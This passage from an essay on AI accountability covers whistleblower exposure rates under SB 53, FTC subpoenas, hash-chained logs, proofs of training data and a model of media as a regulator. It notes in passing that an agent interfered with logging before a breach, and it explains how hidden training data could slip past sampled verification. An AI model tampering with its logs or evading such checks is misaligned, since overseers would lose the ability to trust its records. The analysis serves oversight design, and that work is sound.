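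Employees who know about a concealed incident can reveal it without having to search for it. If 20 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given quarter, the exposure rate is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. That is enough to deter concealment in an ordinary quarter. If legal protection doubles each person's chance, the rate rises to 33%. If only five people know and each has the original 1% chance, the rate is about 5%. A developer can therefore reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people, but it then has fewer people to fix the problem.

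SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. If five of the 20 people qualify and only their chances double, the exposure rate rises from 18% to 22% instead of 33%. (California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.)

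SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list journalists, yet unnamed employees told Reuters that OpenAI had known about the wiki for weeks.

Investigators with legal powers can demand a company's documents without its consent. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC polices deceptive business practices, so it can compare what a company told the public with what its staff wrote at the time. A company can contest a subpoena, but it cannot set the terms of access as it can with an evaluator.

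The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It must first obtain an order, and can then fine the company for breaking it. The inquiry therefore works mainly through *q* and *V*. It may also make engineers more careful about what they put in writing, which would leave less for the next investigator to find.

### Logs that are hard to rewrite

All these people depend on records. The federal guidance calls for preserved evidence and tamper-resistant logs, and GovAI wants rules on which data developers must keep. SB 53 already requires a little of this, because a developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the redacted information for five years.

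Preserving records allows more time for concealed incidents to be exposed. If an incident has a 3% chance of exposure each quarter while its record exists, keeping the record for five years gives a 46% chance of exposure over that period. In the running example, a chance of about 3% a quarter is enough to deter concealment if it continues indefinitely.

A common way to make a log tamper-resistant is to use hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file changes its fingerprint, and finding a second file with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. Each new log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. The developer regularly deposits the latest fingerprint with an outsider, who doesn't need to see the log itself. If the developer later rewrites an old entry, the fingerprints from that entry onward change,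 and the log no longer matches the deposited fingerprint.

This takes few resources, and it comes close to the case in Pei's theory where players can add to a record but not erase from it. But it cannot show that the log was complete to begin with. A developer can switch logging off, or an agent can interfere with it, as happened before the Hugging Face breach. A preserved log may also go unread, as the transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins did at first.

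Victims need records that identify the developer. Hugging Face had a detailed log of the attack but still did not know whose model was responsible. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways of attributing an agent's actions. Attribution raises the exposure rate without giving anyone access to the developer's systems.

### Proving what a model learned from

The same fingerprints can support claims about training data. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the "proof of training data", a procedure by which a developer convinces a verifier that certain data produced a certain model. It is a proof in the sense of strong evidence, since a cheat could still get lucky. It works roughly as follows:

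1. The developer deposits fingerprints of its training data and code. It also commits itself to a random number that fixes the model's starting weights (the adjustable numbers that training changes) and the order of the data, so it cannot pick these later to suit a false story.
2. During training it saves regular checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment.
3. Afterwards it gives the verifier the data, the code and the checkpoints, and the verifier compares them with the fingerprints.
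4. The verifier picks some stretches of training, reruns them from one checkpoint with the declared data, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.
5. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint does unusually well on the data declared just before it. Models briefly overfit to what they have recently seen, so declared data that the developer never used would fail this test.
6. Finally, someone has to confirm that the last checkpoint is the model the public is using.

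Step 4 does the most to reveal omitted data. If the developer secretly added a million novels to one stretch of training, training on the declared data alone would produce different weights. Step 5 helps less because the verifier can only test texts it thinks of. A novelist could ask about one book, but nobody can list everything a developer might have left out.

Rerunning all of the training would take about as much computation as the original run, so the verifier reruns only a sample. If it reruns five of 100 stretches of training, it uses about 5% of the original computation. It then has a 68% chance of catching a developer that hid data in 20 of the stretches, but only a 5% chance if the hidden data was all in one. The verifier also has to allow for some difference between the rerun and the original, because large computing clusters do not reproduce their arithmetic exactly. The effect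 of a small enough amount of hidden data could fall within that allowance and go undetected.

Even a perfect proof identifies a text without showing whether the developer bought or pirated it. It also does not cover books that a company downloaded but never used for training, and Anthropic pirated more books than it chose to train on. A developer could also train one model on pirated books, have it write new text, and train a second model on that text. The second model's proof would be accurate but omit the books, so the verifier would also need a proof for the first model to learn about them.

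The developer controls access throughout, because the verifier needs data and weights that are among the developer's most valuable secrets. In principle, cryptography can remove that difficulty with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. The obstacle has been the amount of computation required. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million weights. Leading models have many thousands of times more weights, and training them takes many steps.

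No leading developer appears to have published a proof of training data for a frontier model in 2025 or 2026. SB 53 doesn't require one, and the EU's public summary is only the provider's own description. A developer could still make a useful start by depositing fingerprints of its data before each training run. If a court later obtained the dataset, it could use the fingerprints to check whether this was the data the developer had committed to, but not whether the developer also trained on other data.

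### Claims that nobody could disprove

Cotra, who worked on METR's report about the Hugging Face breach, argues that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI, because those claims are too imprecise and no company's public claims cover all the important questions. Cotra thinks outsiders first need far more published evidence, and that investigators should work like scientists, testing many hypotheses about a model instead of checking a developer's list of claims.

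In the running example, a claim that no event could contradict has an exposure rate of 0, and more auditors or larger fines don't change that. Cotra's argument therefore limits what every measure in this section can achieve. It also implies that penalties for false statements give developers a reason to prefer vague ones. SB 53 may add to this incentive, since it punishes false statements about catastrophic risk but requires only summaries of the assessments behind them.

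The argument is strongest for overall judgements about risk and much weaker for reports of fact. A claim such as "No agent used a stranger's credentials in last quarter's tests" is precise enough to check, and so is a list of training data. Auditors could start with claims like these while researchers develop better ways to assess overall risk. But customers may mistake a clean audit of these narrower claims for a verdict on overall risk, which is also Desai's worry about narrow scope.

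Publishing evidence would also help with the auditors' own reputations. If evaluators explain their methods and show most of what they relied on, other scientists can judge their work, and Cotra expects that companies would then find it harder to get away with hiring friendly evaluators. Readers would still need to trust the evaluators to some extent. METR, for example, published an appendix on its methods but not the prompts or code it used, and readers have to believe that it did not lie about what it saw.

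### Who pays for the checks

News coverage is a check that needs no law, and reporters exposed several of the incidents of 2026. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models whether coverage could be enough by itself. The model is about safe products, not the honest reports of the running example, but outsiders face a similar choice about whom to rely on.

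Companies in the model make safe or unsafe products, and safe ones cost more to make. Users gain from a safe product and lose twice as much from an unsafe one. They can adopt every product, adopt none, follow a free news source that is no more accurate than a coin toss, or pay for one that investigates. Strategies that earn more than average spread, as in biological evolution, without anyone planning ahead.

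With the paper's main parameter values, a company gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product, and safety costs it 0.1. If every user follows a source that is right 90% of the time, a safe company earns 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.26 and an unsafe one earns 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. If the source is right only 60% of the time, the unsafe company earns more, 0.16 compared with 0.14. Safe development also depended on costs. It collapsed when good information cost users more than about 0.35, or when safety cost companies more than about 0.25.

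Users also lose the incentive to pay for news once nearly all companies are safe. A user who pays 0.1 for news then earns 0.26, while one who adopts everything without reading earns 0.4. Users stop paying, unsafe companies spread by exploiting them, and paying for news becomes worthwhile again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found that this cycle could repeat indefinitely. When they ran the model from more than a million starting points, 38.6% ended with every company unsafe and no user adopting anything. In simulations with small populations, where players occasionally try something new at random, cooperation could recover from that state.

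In this simple model, each user follows one source, no source is biased, and only people who chose the product are harmed. Real reporters sell each story to many readers, so each reader pays little. But the cycle resembles Marinovic and Varas's result about whistle-blowers, who stop investigating when concealment becomes rare. When a developer has a long clean record, its customers have little reason to pay for another audit, and the developer may be most tempted to conceal something. Fixed schedules and public funding would keep the checks going in quiet years, when readers and customers would not pay for them.
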